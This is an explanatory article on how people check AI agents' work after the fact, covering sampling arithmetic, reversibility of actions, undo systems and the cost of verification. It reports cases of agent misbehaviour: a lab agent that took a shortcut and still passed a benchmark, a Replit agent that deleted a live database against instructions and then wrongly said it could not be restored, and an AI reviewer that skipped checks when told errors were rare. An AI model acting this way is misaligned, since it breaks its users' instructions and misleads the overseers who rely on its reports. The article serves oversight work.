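# Checking the work of AI agents after the fact: how unwatched output is inspected, and how its errors are found and corrected

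## What it means to check AI work after the fact

An AI agent is a system that takes a goal from a person, plans how to reach it, and carries out the plan with tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter, or a company's payment software. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise such systems, excluding software that only completes a line of code as someone types. The exclusion matters for checking because a programmer who accepts an autocomplete suggestion has at least seen it, whereas an agent may take fifty steps before anyone sees anything.

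An after-the-fact check is an inspection of an agent's work once the agent has finished. The overseer is the person or organisation that delegated the work and answers for it. They can inspect the output, such as a payment, a report or a code change, and the record, which is the stored log of the agent's actions, tool results and messages. Engineers also call the record a trace or transcript.

Default verification means routinely checking an agent's work, whether or not anything looks wrong. Without it, the overseer relies on complaints, which reveal some errors more reliably than others. For example, a supplier is more likely to report being underpaid than overpaid.

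### Steering, monitoring and auditing

In July 2026 the research institute Data & Society published a study of a computational biology laboratory whose scientists test agents on ordinary lab tasks. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, sort the work of supervising an agent by when it happens:

- **Steering** comes before the run. The user limits which folders and services the agent may touch, sets a budget, supplies context and revises the plan.
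- **Real-time monitoring** happens during the run. The user watches the agent's actions, approves or refuses some of them, and can stop the agent.
- **Post-hoc auditing** comes after the run. The user reviews the output and the record, reconstructs what happened, and corrects the work or runs the agent again.

Post-hoc auditing is another name for checking after the fact. Dhanorkar and colleagues found much the same practices among their developers, but divided steering into settings fixed in advance and plans worked out jointly with the agent.

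Each practice has a weakness. Steering protects only against failures the user anticipated. Monitoring requires someone to interpret fast-changing information while the agent keeps acting. Auditing removes the time pressure, but it happens after the agent has acted, when a mistaken payment, for example, may already have gone through.

Passi and Singh think that research and product design rely too heavily on auditing, and that checking whether an output is accurate can be the shallowest kind of oversight. Their best evidence is a task that used film of fruit flies, recorded while a small light switched on and off. The agent had to compute each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the flies. It skipped the first step and used one heavily labelled fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the final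 numbers fell within the benchmark's tolerance and the agent passed. The scientists noticed the error only when they examined how the agent had reached the result.

This case is a good argument against checking outputs alone, but a weaker one against auditing, because the laboratory caught the problem through an audit. It shows that the overseer sometimes has to read the record, and that reading it is slow.

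### Why so much work goes unwatched

Reading an agent's log can be slow, as an example that Passi and Singh borrow shows. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) ran Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents: one plans, one writes code, one executes it, one reads files and one browses the web. They gave it a trivia question that a person could answer with a list and a map: of the US cities where presidents were born, which two lie farthest apart from west to east? The agents exchanged 90 messages before they answered, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at an ordinary speed.

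The answer was also wrong; the right pair is Braintree and Honolulu. A second question, about a baseball player's 1977 season, took 71 messages and 6,368 words and also ended in a wrong answer. These two examples show how long the logs can be, but not how often such systems err, because Epperson and colleagues chose questions that the team consistently failed. An overseer can check the answer in minutes without opening the log, but to learn why it is wrong, someone has to go through the messages. The developers whom Epperson and colleagues interviewed did this by dumping everything into one text file and reading it afterwards.

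Watching an agent live is no easier than checking its work afterwards, and users' behaviour reflects that. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally prompted users for permission before it acts. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have by default sent each action to an automated classifier instead of the user.

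Anthropic published these numbers to justify that change, which is a reason for some suspicion. A 97% approval rate would also be sensible if 97% of the commands were harmless. Paid testers in Anthropic's own experiment caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown, which is better evidence of inattention.

Some people let agents act without close review because approval prompts are numerous and many are uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that users who don't approve actions automatically must answer hundreds of prompts per session, and it counts automatic approval as a factor in 80 of the 290 reports it examines. A request to run a setup script looks routine, yet whoever approves it authorises all the code inside the script. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes one practitioner who clicks through repeated prompts without looking closely and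 another who sometimes bypasses them from the start.

Permission figures, however, cover only actions, and someone who approves every command without checking it may still read the finished code carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about both habits in August and September 2026. Of all respondents, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so they were hardly more careful with actions than respondents overall. Only 20% reported logging or auditing what their agents did. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the survey probably overstates their diligence.

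The best data on how often nobody looks at an agent's output come from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and submit changes as "pull requests", which someone then accepts or rejects. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Where there was a review, it often came from software alone. Their counts imply that about 84% of the pull requests had no human reviewer on record.

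That sounds damning until one looks at the comparison group. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, the same arithmetic gives 70% without a human reviewer for agents' work and 69% for people's. Those projects were lax about everything. (A person may also read a change and accept it without leaving a comment, and the data cannot reveal that.)

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of accepted agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, about the rate for human work. But in 40% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 22% for human-written changes. Agents' work gets either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether that developer counts as an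 independent reviewer, and Agarwal and colleagues say their data cannot settle the question.

In a 2026 LeadDev poll of 377 managers and engineers, reported by Inc. Russia, 82% said that staff still check most or all AI-written code by hand. But 58% said that people understand only the general intent of the code, and just 22% said that their company counts the defects found after release.

The evidence suggests that people look at much of the output, though often shallowly, and pay far less attention to the actions behind it. Growing volume makes this worse even where checking habits improve. By Anthropic's count, the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and 69% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up. Office work seems to be heading the same way. The Los Angeles Times, in *AI is cutting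 hours of office work* (2026), reported on a survey of 6,000 workers who spend more than six hours a week checking and repairing AI output or rerunning their requests. An AI company sponsors the institute behind that survey, though the finding is unfavorable to AI products.

### What a small sample repairs

If the overseer cannot read everything, the natural response is to read some of it. It helps to work through what that achieves.

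Suppose a company's agent processes 10,000 invoices a month and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. A clerk inspects a random 5% of the month's invoices, or 500. About 10 of the wrong invoices will be in that sample, though the number will vary by chance, falling between 4 and 16 in most months. If the clerk spots 70% of the errors in the sample (an assumed figure, since reviewers' measured detection rates vary a good deal), she catches about 7, and about 193 wrong invoices go through.

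In general, an error gets corrected only if the overseer inspects the item, the inspection finds the error, and there is still time to put it right. The chances multiply:

**share of errors corrected = *f* × *s* × *c***

Here *f* is the sampling share, the part of finished work that the overseer inspects. The detection rate *s* is the chance that an inspection finds an existing error, and *c* is the share of found errors that the overseer can still correct. For the clerk, if every error is still correctable, the result is 0.05 × 0.7 × 1, or 3.5%, which is 7 out of 200. If half of the found errors are payments that nobody can recover, the result drops to 1.75%, or three or four invoices a month.

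The formula assumes a random draw. An overseer who can guess where the errors are will do better, and *f* then has to stand for the share of *errors* that land in the inspected pile. With a random draw, there is no clever way around the numbers:

| Invoices inspected | Wrong ones among them | Found at 70% detection | Wrong ones left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 10 | 7 | 193 |
| 2,000 (20%) | 40 | 28 | 172 |
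| 5,000 (50%) | 100 | 70 | 130 |
| 10,000 (100%) | 200 | 140 | 60 |

A clerk who checks a 5% sample of the invoices can correct no more than 5% of all the errors, even without missing any in the sample. Inspecting every invoice would still leave 60 wrong, and it would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent. Whether any option in the table is worth the clerk's wages depends on the break-even error rate, below which checking costs more than the errors it would catch.

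As a repair method, then, a small random sample is close to useless. Its real product is a measurement. Seven errors in 500 invoices is 1.4%. Since the clerk finds only 70% of what is there, the company divides by 0.7 and gets 2%, which points to about 200 wrong invoices in the month. Five hundred inspections have told the company something about all 10,000. (If it forgets the division, it will report 140 and believe its agent to be better than it is.)

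In a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff by Splunk, a company that sells monitoring software, 62% said they often use agents to diagnose failures in their systems, yet over half said they cannot measure whether the diagnoses are correct (Help Net Security, *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, 2026).

A measurement is useful only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose that four of the clerk's seven errors involve one supplier, whose new invoice layout puts the tax where the agent looks for the total. The company can search the month's other invoices from that supplier, fix the agent's instructions, and hold those payments until it has done both. That might prevent a hundred errors over the following months. If the clerk just corrects her seven invoices, files her report and starts on the next 500, the company gets only seven corrections from 500 inspections.

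### Five assumptions behind the arithmetic

The invoice example is tidy because it quietly takes five things for granted. Real work breaks each of them.

1. **The error leaves evidence.** A wrong total is visible on the invoice. The shortcut in the fruit-fly task was invisible in the output and showed up only in the record of the run. Had nobody kept that record, the laboratory would have gone on believing that its agent could do the task.

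2. **Someone finds the error while correction is still possible.** A company can recover an overpayment from a regular supplier next month. It will struggle to recover one from a supplier that has since gone bankrupt. A deleted file or a leaked password may be past repair within minutes, and a monthly sample is then just a way of learning about it.

3. **The checker can recognise the error.** Passi and Singh describe another hazard from the same laboratory. Python numbers the items in a list from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs, the plot looks plausible, and every label sits on the wrong moment. A checker who does not know to look for this will pass it. In the survey of office workers, 41% said that they sometimes deliver AI-generated work they could not explain if asked, and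 it is hard to see how they could check it.

4. **The inspected work represents the rest.** A random draw of 500 invoices does, within the limits of chance. The first 500 of the month do not, if the troublesome supplier sends its bills on the 28th. Nor does last month's sample, if someone has changed the agent since.

5. **A finding leads to action.** In Splunk's survey 38% said that their organisation had not decided which team owns a misbehaving agent. Passi and Singh want organisations to settle in advance who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials, order a rerun or contest an output before anyone relies on it. In the invoice example, that means the clerk who finds the faulty layout must be able to stop the next payment run, or know whom to ring.

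## Deciding which work can wait for a later check

An error found in a later check can be fixed only if it is still reversible by then. So before choosing how to check, an overseer has to decide which of the agent's actions may take effect before anyone has looked at them. The invoice agent can fill in a ledger entry tonight and the clerk can read it next week. It is harder to decide whether the agent may also send the money tonight, because the payment may no longer be recoverable when the clerk checks it.

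In *GoEx*, a design for software that carries out actions chosen by a language model, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make an early argument for letting agents act before a person checks their work. At the time, people usually read a model's proposed code or command before running it, which Patil and colleagues call "pre-facto validation". They argue that understanding code is notoriously difficult, while looking at what it has done is often easy. They propose "post-facto validation", in which the software acts and a person then judges the result. For example, someone who cannot follow a script that renames 400 photographs can still open the folder and check the new names.

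They admit that letting an agent act before its work is checked could be unacceptable in many applications, and propose two safeguards. The first is the ability to undo actions. If a service has no undo, the software can sometimes build its own, for instance by saving a copy of an email before the agent deletes it. The second is damage confinement, which is for actions that can't be undone. The user limits in advance how much harm the agent can do, perhaps by letting it read email but not send any. A user who accepts the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address may still want to keep the agent away from their bank.

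Undoing an agent's work is most useful when the mistake is visible in the result. In the fruit-fly analysis the final numbers looked right, so someone checking them would have seen no reason to undo anything. Patil and colleagues also note that nobody can unsend an email after a while, and a check that happens days later will often be too late to reverse such actions.

### Restoring, compensating, or neither

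Deleting a Slack message is one of the examples of undo in *GoEx*. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, are stricter, because people who have read a message still know what it said. They set three requirements for restoring things exactly:

1. Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever is responsible for the action can already write that state back, without another person's help.
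3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Compensation is a weaker remedy, in which a later action makes up for the earlier one but leaves a difference the overseer can accept, as when a supplier refunds an overpayment a month late. Some actions have neither remedy.

| What the invoice agent does | What the company can do later | What can spoil the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites a ledger entry | Restore the old entry from a saved copy | A colleague has since edited the entry |
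| Changes a supplier's bank details | Restore the old details | A payment has already gone to the new account |
| Overpays a regular supplier | Ask for a refund or a credit on the next bill | The supplier refuses, or is bankrupt |
| Sends one supplier's prices to a competitor | Ask the competitor to delete the file | The competitor has read it |

A settled payment fails the second requirement because the company cannot take the money back by itself. The company gets compensation if the supplier is willing, but if the recipient is a fraudster, the money is probably gone. The same action can therefore be safe or quite unsafe to leave for a later check, depending on who receives the payment.

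Waghmare and Sufi turn these distinctions into five classes. R0 actions only read. R1 actions can be undone exactly, and R2 actions can be compensated for within limits the overseer accepts. R3 is the default for a destructive change inside a closed system when the classifier has only the tool's own description. R4 covers disclosure to outsiders and any action the classifier does not recognise. An action with several effects takes the class of the worst one. In the default setup, the software asks a person before any action in R2 or above.

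They applied the scheme to 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. They found that 333 of the tools only read data, and they put 115 of the other 203 in R4. These figures count tools rather than actions, and an agent may use harmless tools far more often than dangerous ones.

The labels are unreliable. Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the original ones. In 67 of the 73 disagreements, he placed the tool in a higher class. The sample included all 31 tools originally in R1, but he left only two tools there. Some of the disagreements are over whether an automatic notification counts as an outsider seeing the change, and neither set of labels is definitive. Still, anyone making such a list for their own agent should doubt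 the "fully reversible" entries first.

Asking a person about everything outside R0 and R1 also produces many prompts. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary benchmark runs, their software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about once every five actions. That rate is bearable for one short task, but for an agent that processes 10,000 invoices a month, it would bring back the stream of prompts that people click through.

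An agent's claim about whether an action can be undone deserves little trust. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, which hosts such projects. Although he had told the agent to change nothing, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. By Lemkin's public account, the agent then told him that a rollback could not recover the data, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

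If he had believed the agent, he would have written off data that he could restore. Trusting a backup that didn't exist would have been worse. An overseer can avoid both mistakes by testing the restore before giving the agent access. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which is a form of damage confinement.

### Systems that hold back, rewind or reverse an agent's actions

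Several systems from 2026 try to increase the range of actions that can safely be checked later. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this by delaying the actions' effects. The agent's file changes go into a shadow copy that only the agent can see. Its outgoing messages and service requests wait in an outbox. Cordon records which earlier results each of them draws on, and it checks the whole task before releasing anything.

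Checking the task as a whole catches problems that checking each step separately would miss. Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains an access key, summarises the log, and drafts a Slack message from the summary. Reading logs and updating the team are both normal, but together the steps may publish the key.

Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows containing risks of this sort. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. That result is less impressive because the same people designed Cordon and the test cases. An overseer also can't infer from it how many real mistakes Cordon's rules would recognise, since they might miss, for example, an invoice total that is wrong but properly formatted.

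The rollback test is more persuasive. In 15 trials based on five scripted failures, Cordon left no stray changes and the work could resume every time. The ordinary restore and reset commands of Git, a program that tracks versions of files, typically left 73 differences behind. Cordon slowed the work moderately, from an average of 26 seconds per task to 31 when every request for approval was granted. However, it covers only the operations that pass through it, and once a message has left the outbox, it can only keep a log.

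The outbox is the most useful idea in these systems for checking after the fact, because it separates when the agent finishes from when its work affects the outside world. The clerk can inspect a day's finished payments at four o'clock, and the company can send them to the bank at five.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets an agent return to an earlier point in its own work. At each decision, the software saves the files in the agent's workspace and the agent's context, which is the text it is working from. An agent that gets stuck picks an earlier checkpoint, restores both, and keeps a note of what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the context but not the files, so that the two no longer matched, success fell to 43.9%, below the rate without rewinding.

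One of their cases shows how easily a replacement file can be mistaken for a restored original. The task included six deliberately damaged astronomical image files, which the agent had to leave unchanged. It used a wrong setting and overwrote them with valid images. An agent that could not rewind later made new damaged files. The image library rejected these, as it should, but they were not the originals, so the task failed. The agent with AgentRewind recovered the originals and finished the task.

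AgentRewind restores only workspace files, so it cannot undo a request already sent to an outside service. The agents in the test also got feedback from an automatic grader on which requirement they had failed, but the invoice agent gets no such feedback after a wrong payment.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to remote databases. Its software copies the rows a change will affect, makes the change and records which rows it touched, all in a single transaction, so that either every step happens or none does. To undo changes, it applies the opposite changes in reverse order and restores the local files and running programs to the same point. It refuses any request it cannot reverse.

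Planarian was tested on nine system-administration tasks, 16 software-building tasks, 50 database tasks and three games. It added between 1% and 3% to the running time of the administration, software-building and database tasks. The tests replayed recorded actions to measure the overhead of saving and restoring, not whether an overseer could repair a real mistake discovered a week later. The remote part works only for SQL databases and assumes that nobody else changes the same data in the meantime. That assumption would fail within hours for a company ledger that colleagues and the payment system update all day.

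Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when other people change a file or database before an agent's work is undone. Restoring a whole file from a saved copy erased everything someone else had written since. A more careful method compared the saved version, the agent's version and the current one. It kept later edits to other paragraphs but had to leave overlapping edits for a person to resolve. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added to it, and the database looked just as it had before the agent started. Even with a perfect backup, an agent's work gets harder to undo cleanly the longer other people build on it.

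The means of undoing an action also has to be in place before the agent acts. If an agent changes a time limit from 30 seconds to 60 and nobody recorded the old value, it can't be recovered from the new setting alone. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that modify their own settings and tools in a simulated environment. Of 478 useful modifications, 197 failed a test of whether the agent's undo procedure worked from a range of starting points. A basic set of undo commands was enough to reverse 48 of the 197, and a richer set that could also restore files and the order of processing steps was enough for 191. Most of the failures were fixable, but only if someone had provided the right commands and saved the right information in advance.

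Even a successful restore may leave the cause of the error in place. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude annotate 95 failed runs. Claude judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them, but that in 56 the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. These counts are rough, because Claude rated its confidence as high for fewer than half of its records. Wang and colleagues also warn that a restored agent can repeat a payment it has already made, which would be a second error for the invoice company.

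### What the delay costs

Detection delay is the time between an error and its discovery. For a fault that keeps producing errors, the damage grows in proportion:

**errors before discovery = errors per day × detection delay in days**

The invoice agent's 200 monthly errors come to 10 per working day in a month of 20 working days. Suppose one fault causes all of them. If it starts just after a check, it produces 200 wrong payments before the next one when checks are monthly, and 10 when they are daily. A fault that starts at a random time runs for half the interval on average, so the average is 100 wrong payments with monthly checks and 5 with daily checks.

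All this assumes that the first check after the fault begins will notice it. A small sample may not. If the clerk spreads her 500 monthly inspections evenly, she looks at 25 invoices a day, and those contain on average half an error. At a 70% detection rate, her chance of finding at least one is

**1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.7)²⁵ ≈ 30%**

She will find the fault after three to four days on average, and by then the agent will have made about 34 wrong payments. If she saves all 500 inspections for the end of the month, she is almost certain to find the fault, but only after 200 wrong payments. Spreading the same work over daily checks cuts the damage to about a sixth. The gain will be smaller if the agent also makes unrelated errors, because she can't conclude from a single wrong invoice that something new has gone wrong.

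Daily checking matters most when remedies expire. If a bank will try to recall a transfer only within the first few days, a monthly check comes too late for nearly every payment. Checking can wait until after an action only if there is still time to notice an error, which may take days, and use the remedy. The company can also postpone the action. If suppliers allow 30 days for payment, holding each payment until the next afternoon does little harm, and the wrong payments that the clerk catches are never sent.

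### Should someone watch while the agent works?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think it is a mistake to leave checking until later. Agents can take actions with damaging or irreversible consequences, and their errors follow patterns that reviewing outputs does not reveal. Testing beforehand is not enough, because agents are valuable for their flexibility and nobody can list every sequence of actions they might take. They conclude that someone has to judge an agent's actions as it takes them. They cite the Replit deletion as one example.

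The premises are better supported than the conclusion, because an error that isn't visible in the output may still be visible in the record, as the fruit-fly flaw was. The overseer can read the record after the run if someone has kept it.

Mitchell and colleagues themselves make much of the case against watching agents live. An agent's plans, tool calls and messages arrive quickly, in dense text spread over several components, and users often can't follow them. Long use of automation also wears down the skills a supervisor needs in an emergency, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. Anthropic's paid testers were overseeing an agent in real time when they missed most of the dangerous commands.

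They recommend batch review, in which the agent finishes a sensible unit of work and a person then examines all the changes together. They also want audits of past decisions. Both remedies are compatible with checking after the fact and don't require constant watching.

They are right about actions that nobody can undo or compensate for, such as sending a confidential file to an outsider, deleting data without a tested backup, or paying a large sum into an unfamiliar account. A later check can only reveal the loss. Stopping the agent before that one action, which Mitchell and colleagues call action gating, protects the overseer and is much less demanding than following all fifty steps. Someone watching Replit's agent would have had to spot the destructive command among many routine ones. Login details that didn't let the agent change the live database would have prevented the deletion even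 with nobody watching.

Long tasks give another reason to check work before it is finished. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure became visible, and in most of those no agent acted on it. An early check could have prevented a good deal of wasted work, although a person skimming the same messages might not have seen the problem. Wang and colleagues would have a separate judge read the unused evidence.

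It is better to review work afterwards when the overseer can undo it or has not yet released it, as with ledger entries, draft reports and code that nobody is running. The reviewer can take her time, compare items, and open the record when something looks odd. Payments to regular suppliers fall in between, because the company can usually get the money back, but only with trouble. It might let the agent make payments of up to $500 to known suppliers without approval and hold larger ones for the clerk. The company also needs a limit on the day's total, because 10 wrong payments of $500 a day could still send $5,000 astray.

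## Deciding how much checking is worth its cost

The clerk could spend one minute on an invoice or twenty. With more time the clerk finds more errors, but each extra minute turns up fewer than the one before, and eventually a minute of checking costs more than it saves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works out where that point lies. It is a preprint by an independent researcher, so its new experiment calls for some caution, but the underlying mathematics comes from search theory, which B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

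### The break-even error rate

Lijo treats checking as a search. If an invoice contains an error that the clerk hasn't found yet, her chance of finding it in the next minute is the same however long she has been looking. The detection rate after *V* minutes is then

**s = 1 − exp(−V/κ)**

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is 5 minutes, a five-minute check finds 63% of errors, ten minutes find 86%, and fifteen find 95%. The clerk's 70% detection rate in the earlier examples works out at six minutes per invoice.

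The other two quantities are *R*, the work of repairing an error found during the check, and *c*, the loss from an error that escapes. Lijo measures both in minutes of work and uses *R* = 10 and *c* = 600 as an example. Financial losses can be converted to minutes. If the clerk costs $50 an hour, an unrecoverable overpayment of $500 is worth 600 minutes of her time.

Finding an error therefore saves *c* − *R*, or 590 minutes. An invoice contains an error with probability *q*, and at the start of a check the clerk finds an existing error at a rate of 1/κ per minute. Her first minute saves about *q*(*c* − *R*)/κ minutes on average, and it is worth spending only if that exceeds one. Solving for *q* gives the break-even error rate:

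**q₀ = κ / (c − R) = 5 / 590 ≈ 0.85%**

If the agent gets fewer than 0.85% of invoices wrong, the first minute of checking costs more than it saves. Later minutes save even less, so the clerk shouldn't check at all. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) applies the same test in a broader model of when to hand work to an AI system. In that model, a worker who delegates skips verification when even the first bit isn't worthwhile.

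### How long a check should last

Above the break-even rate, the clerk should start checking, and the same reasoning shows when she should stop. After *V* minutes, the chance that the invoice contains an error she has missed has fallen to *q* × exp(−*V*/κ). The next minute is worth spending until that chance reaches the break-even rate. Setting the two equal and solving for *V* gives the best checking time:

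**V\* = κ × ln(q / q₀)**

For the invoice agent, with its 2% error rate, this is 5 × ln(2.36), or 4.3 minutes. A check of that length finds 58% of the errors.

Without any check, errors lead to an average of 0.02 × 600 = 12 minutes of later trouble per invoice. With the best check, the average total is about 9.5 minutes: 4.3 of checking, 0.1 of repairs and 5.1 of trouble from errors the check misses. A longer check would find more errors but increase the total time.

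A check can be well worth the time it takes on every invoice and still require far more staff than the company has. Saving 2.5 minutes on each of 10,000 invoices adds up to about 420 hours a month, but to get that saving the company has to spend some 716 hours on checking, which is the full working time of four or five clerks. The clerk in the earlier examples, who spends six minutes on each of 500 invoices, uses 50 hours.

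The formula assumes that each invoice has at most one error that matters, that the clerk never flags a correct invoice, and that every repair works. It also assumes a steady chance of finding an error, which is doubtful for very short checks. If the clerk spread her 50 hours evenly over all 10,000 invoices, she would have 18 seconds for each and would spend most of that time opening the file, yet the formula gives about 12 errors found instead of 7.

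### What does an escaped error cost?

Of the four numbers, *c* is the hardest to know, because the errors that matter most may be rare. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. Experts rated the severity of cases in which GPT-5's work had lost to a professional's. They marked roughly 3% of these failures as catastrophic, meaning that using the work would have been harmful or dangerously wrong. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar".

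Suppose the invoice agent's errors are similarly uneven. Of every 100, 97 take an hour each to sort out and three take 300 hours each, perhaps because a large payment went to a fraudster. The average is just under ten hours, close to Lijo's 600 minutes, and those three errors account for nine-tenths of it.

A company that has seen only 20 errors has probably seen none of the expensive ones. It would estimate *c* at 60 minutes, calculate a break-even rate of 10%, and stop checking an agent that it ought to check. Past complaints are therefore a poor basis for estimating *c* when one bad payment can cost more than a year of small errors. The company should also estimate the cost of the worst plausible error, and limit it with the controls from the previous section, such as payment limits.

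### A better agent may let just as many errors through

Under the formula, the clerk stops checking when the chance of an unfound error has fallen to the break-even rate, which doesn't depend on how good the agent is. So if she always checks for the best length of time, she misses the same number of errors each month whether the agent gets 10% of invoices wrong or 1%.

| Agent's error rate | Best check per invoice | Checking per month | Errors that escape per month |
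|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 2,057 hours | 85 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 1,479 hours | 85 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 716 hours | 85 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 138 hours | 85 |
| 0.5% | none | none | 50 |

A company that switches from an agent with a 10% error rate to one with a 1% error rate saves over 1,900 hours of checking a month. But its suppliers don't benefit until the error rate drops below 0.85% and the clerk stops checking altogether.

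This happens because the clerk checks less as the agent improves. If she kept spending 4.3 minutes per invoice after the error rate fell from 2% to 1%, she would miss only 42 errors. By Lijo's accounting that would not be worthwhile, since the extra checking would take about a minute per invoice more than it saves. An overseer who has promised customers fewer mistakes might do it anyway.

Making errors easier to find is a better way to reduce the number that escape. Suppose the agent highlights where it found the total on each invoice, and this halves κ to 2.5 minutes. The break-even rate also halves, and the number of escaped errors falls from 85 to 42. The best check shortens slightly to 3.9 minutes, and the average cost per invoice falls from 9.5 minutes to 6.6.

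The last column is exactly constant because of the detection formula. When Lijo tried curves on which the chance of finding an error rises or falls during the check, the logarithmic rule no longer held and the escape rate varied with the agent's quality. The escape rate also varies if the clerk stops at the first error she finds instead of always using her full time. In that case, 0.84% of invoices pass with an error when the agent's error rate is 2%, but 0.60% do when it is 30%, so slightly more errors escape with the better agent. Even with these changes, a reviewer who checks less as the agent improves loses some or all of the gain in quality.

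### Trusting the agent too much

All of this assumes that the clerk knows the error rate. Suppose she believes it is 0.2% when it is 2%. Since 0.2% is below break-even, she stops checking. She records 716 fewer hours a month, but 115 more errors go uncaught, and the company is about 420 hours worse off overall. The loss may not appear for months, and it may fall on another department.

If the agent is bad enough that even an over-trusting clerk still does some checking, the loss has a simple form. Let her underestimate the error rate by a factor *m*. Her checks get shorter by κ × ln *m* minutes, and *m* times as many errors escape. Each of the additional errors costs *c* − *R*, so together they cost κ(*m* − 1) minutes per invoice. Subtracting the time she saved leaves

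**loss from over-trust = κ × (m − 1 − ln m)**

When κ is 5 minutes, underestimating the error rate tenfold appears to save the clerk about 12 minutes per invoice, while the company loses 33.5 minutes. Overestimating it tenfold wastes only 7 minutes on unnecessary checking. An overseer who is unsure how good an agent is should therefore lean towards distrust.

The formula for the size of the loss assumes a steady detection rate. Lijo proves that the direction of the loss is the same for any detection curve. If a reviewer chooses the best checking time for the error rate they believe, lowering that belief never makes them check longer or let fewer errors through.

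### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these predictions in 540 separate sessions with an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked short briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. In most tests, Lijo had put one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The correct figures came from company filings made since July 2026, after developers had collected the AI models' training data, so the reviewer couldn't already know them. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered a whole brief.

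Under the reviewer's instructions, a lookup counted as three minutes and an error that reached the client counted as ten hours (600 minutes). Checking every line took 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile when the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%.

When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. The formula recommends increasing the checks gradually, but in 96% of these reviews the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews, and from 10% upwards it always checked everything. Partial checks would have been useful, since in another test a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

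The test of over-trust gave the reviewer the same 40 drafts with different descriptions of the agent that wrote them. When Lijo gave the true error rate, 30%, the reviewer caught every error. When Lijo said the rate was 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. Based on the time values in the reviewer's instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors.

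Warning the reviewer to treat claims about the agent's track record as unverified barely helped, and errors still got through in 17.5% of briefs. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Every failure came from not looking, since the reviewer corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it.

This is good evidence that a false error rate in an AI reviewer's instructions can make it stop checking, but much weaker evidence for the formulas. A reviewer that follows the prices in its instructions will check less when told that errors are rare, so the main result is close to a test of whether it can do arithmetic. The experiment used one reviewer model, and the over-trust comparison used only 40 drafts. The increase in escaped errors could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 35 percentage points. Lijo collected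 no data on people, who aren't told the price of a missed error and may get tired or bored.

The result still suggests not giving an AI reviewer an error rate that nobody has measured recently. In a separate test, Lijo told the reviewer nothing about the drafts' reliability, and it checked every line of all 20. This was wasteful, because none of the drafts contained an error, but it was a safer mistake than checking too little.

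### The price of stopping checks

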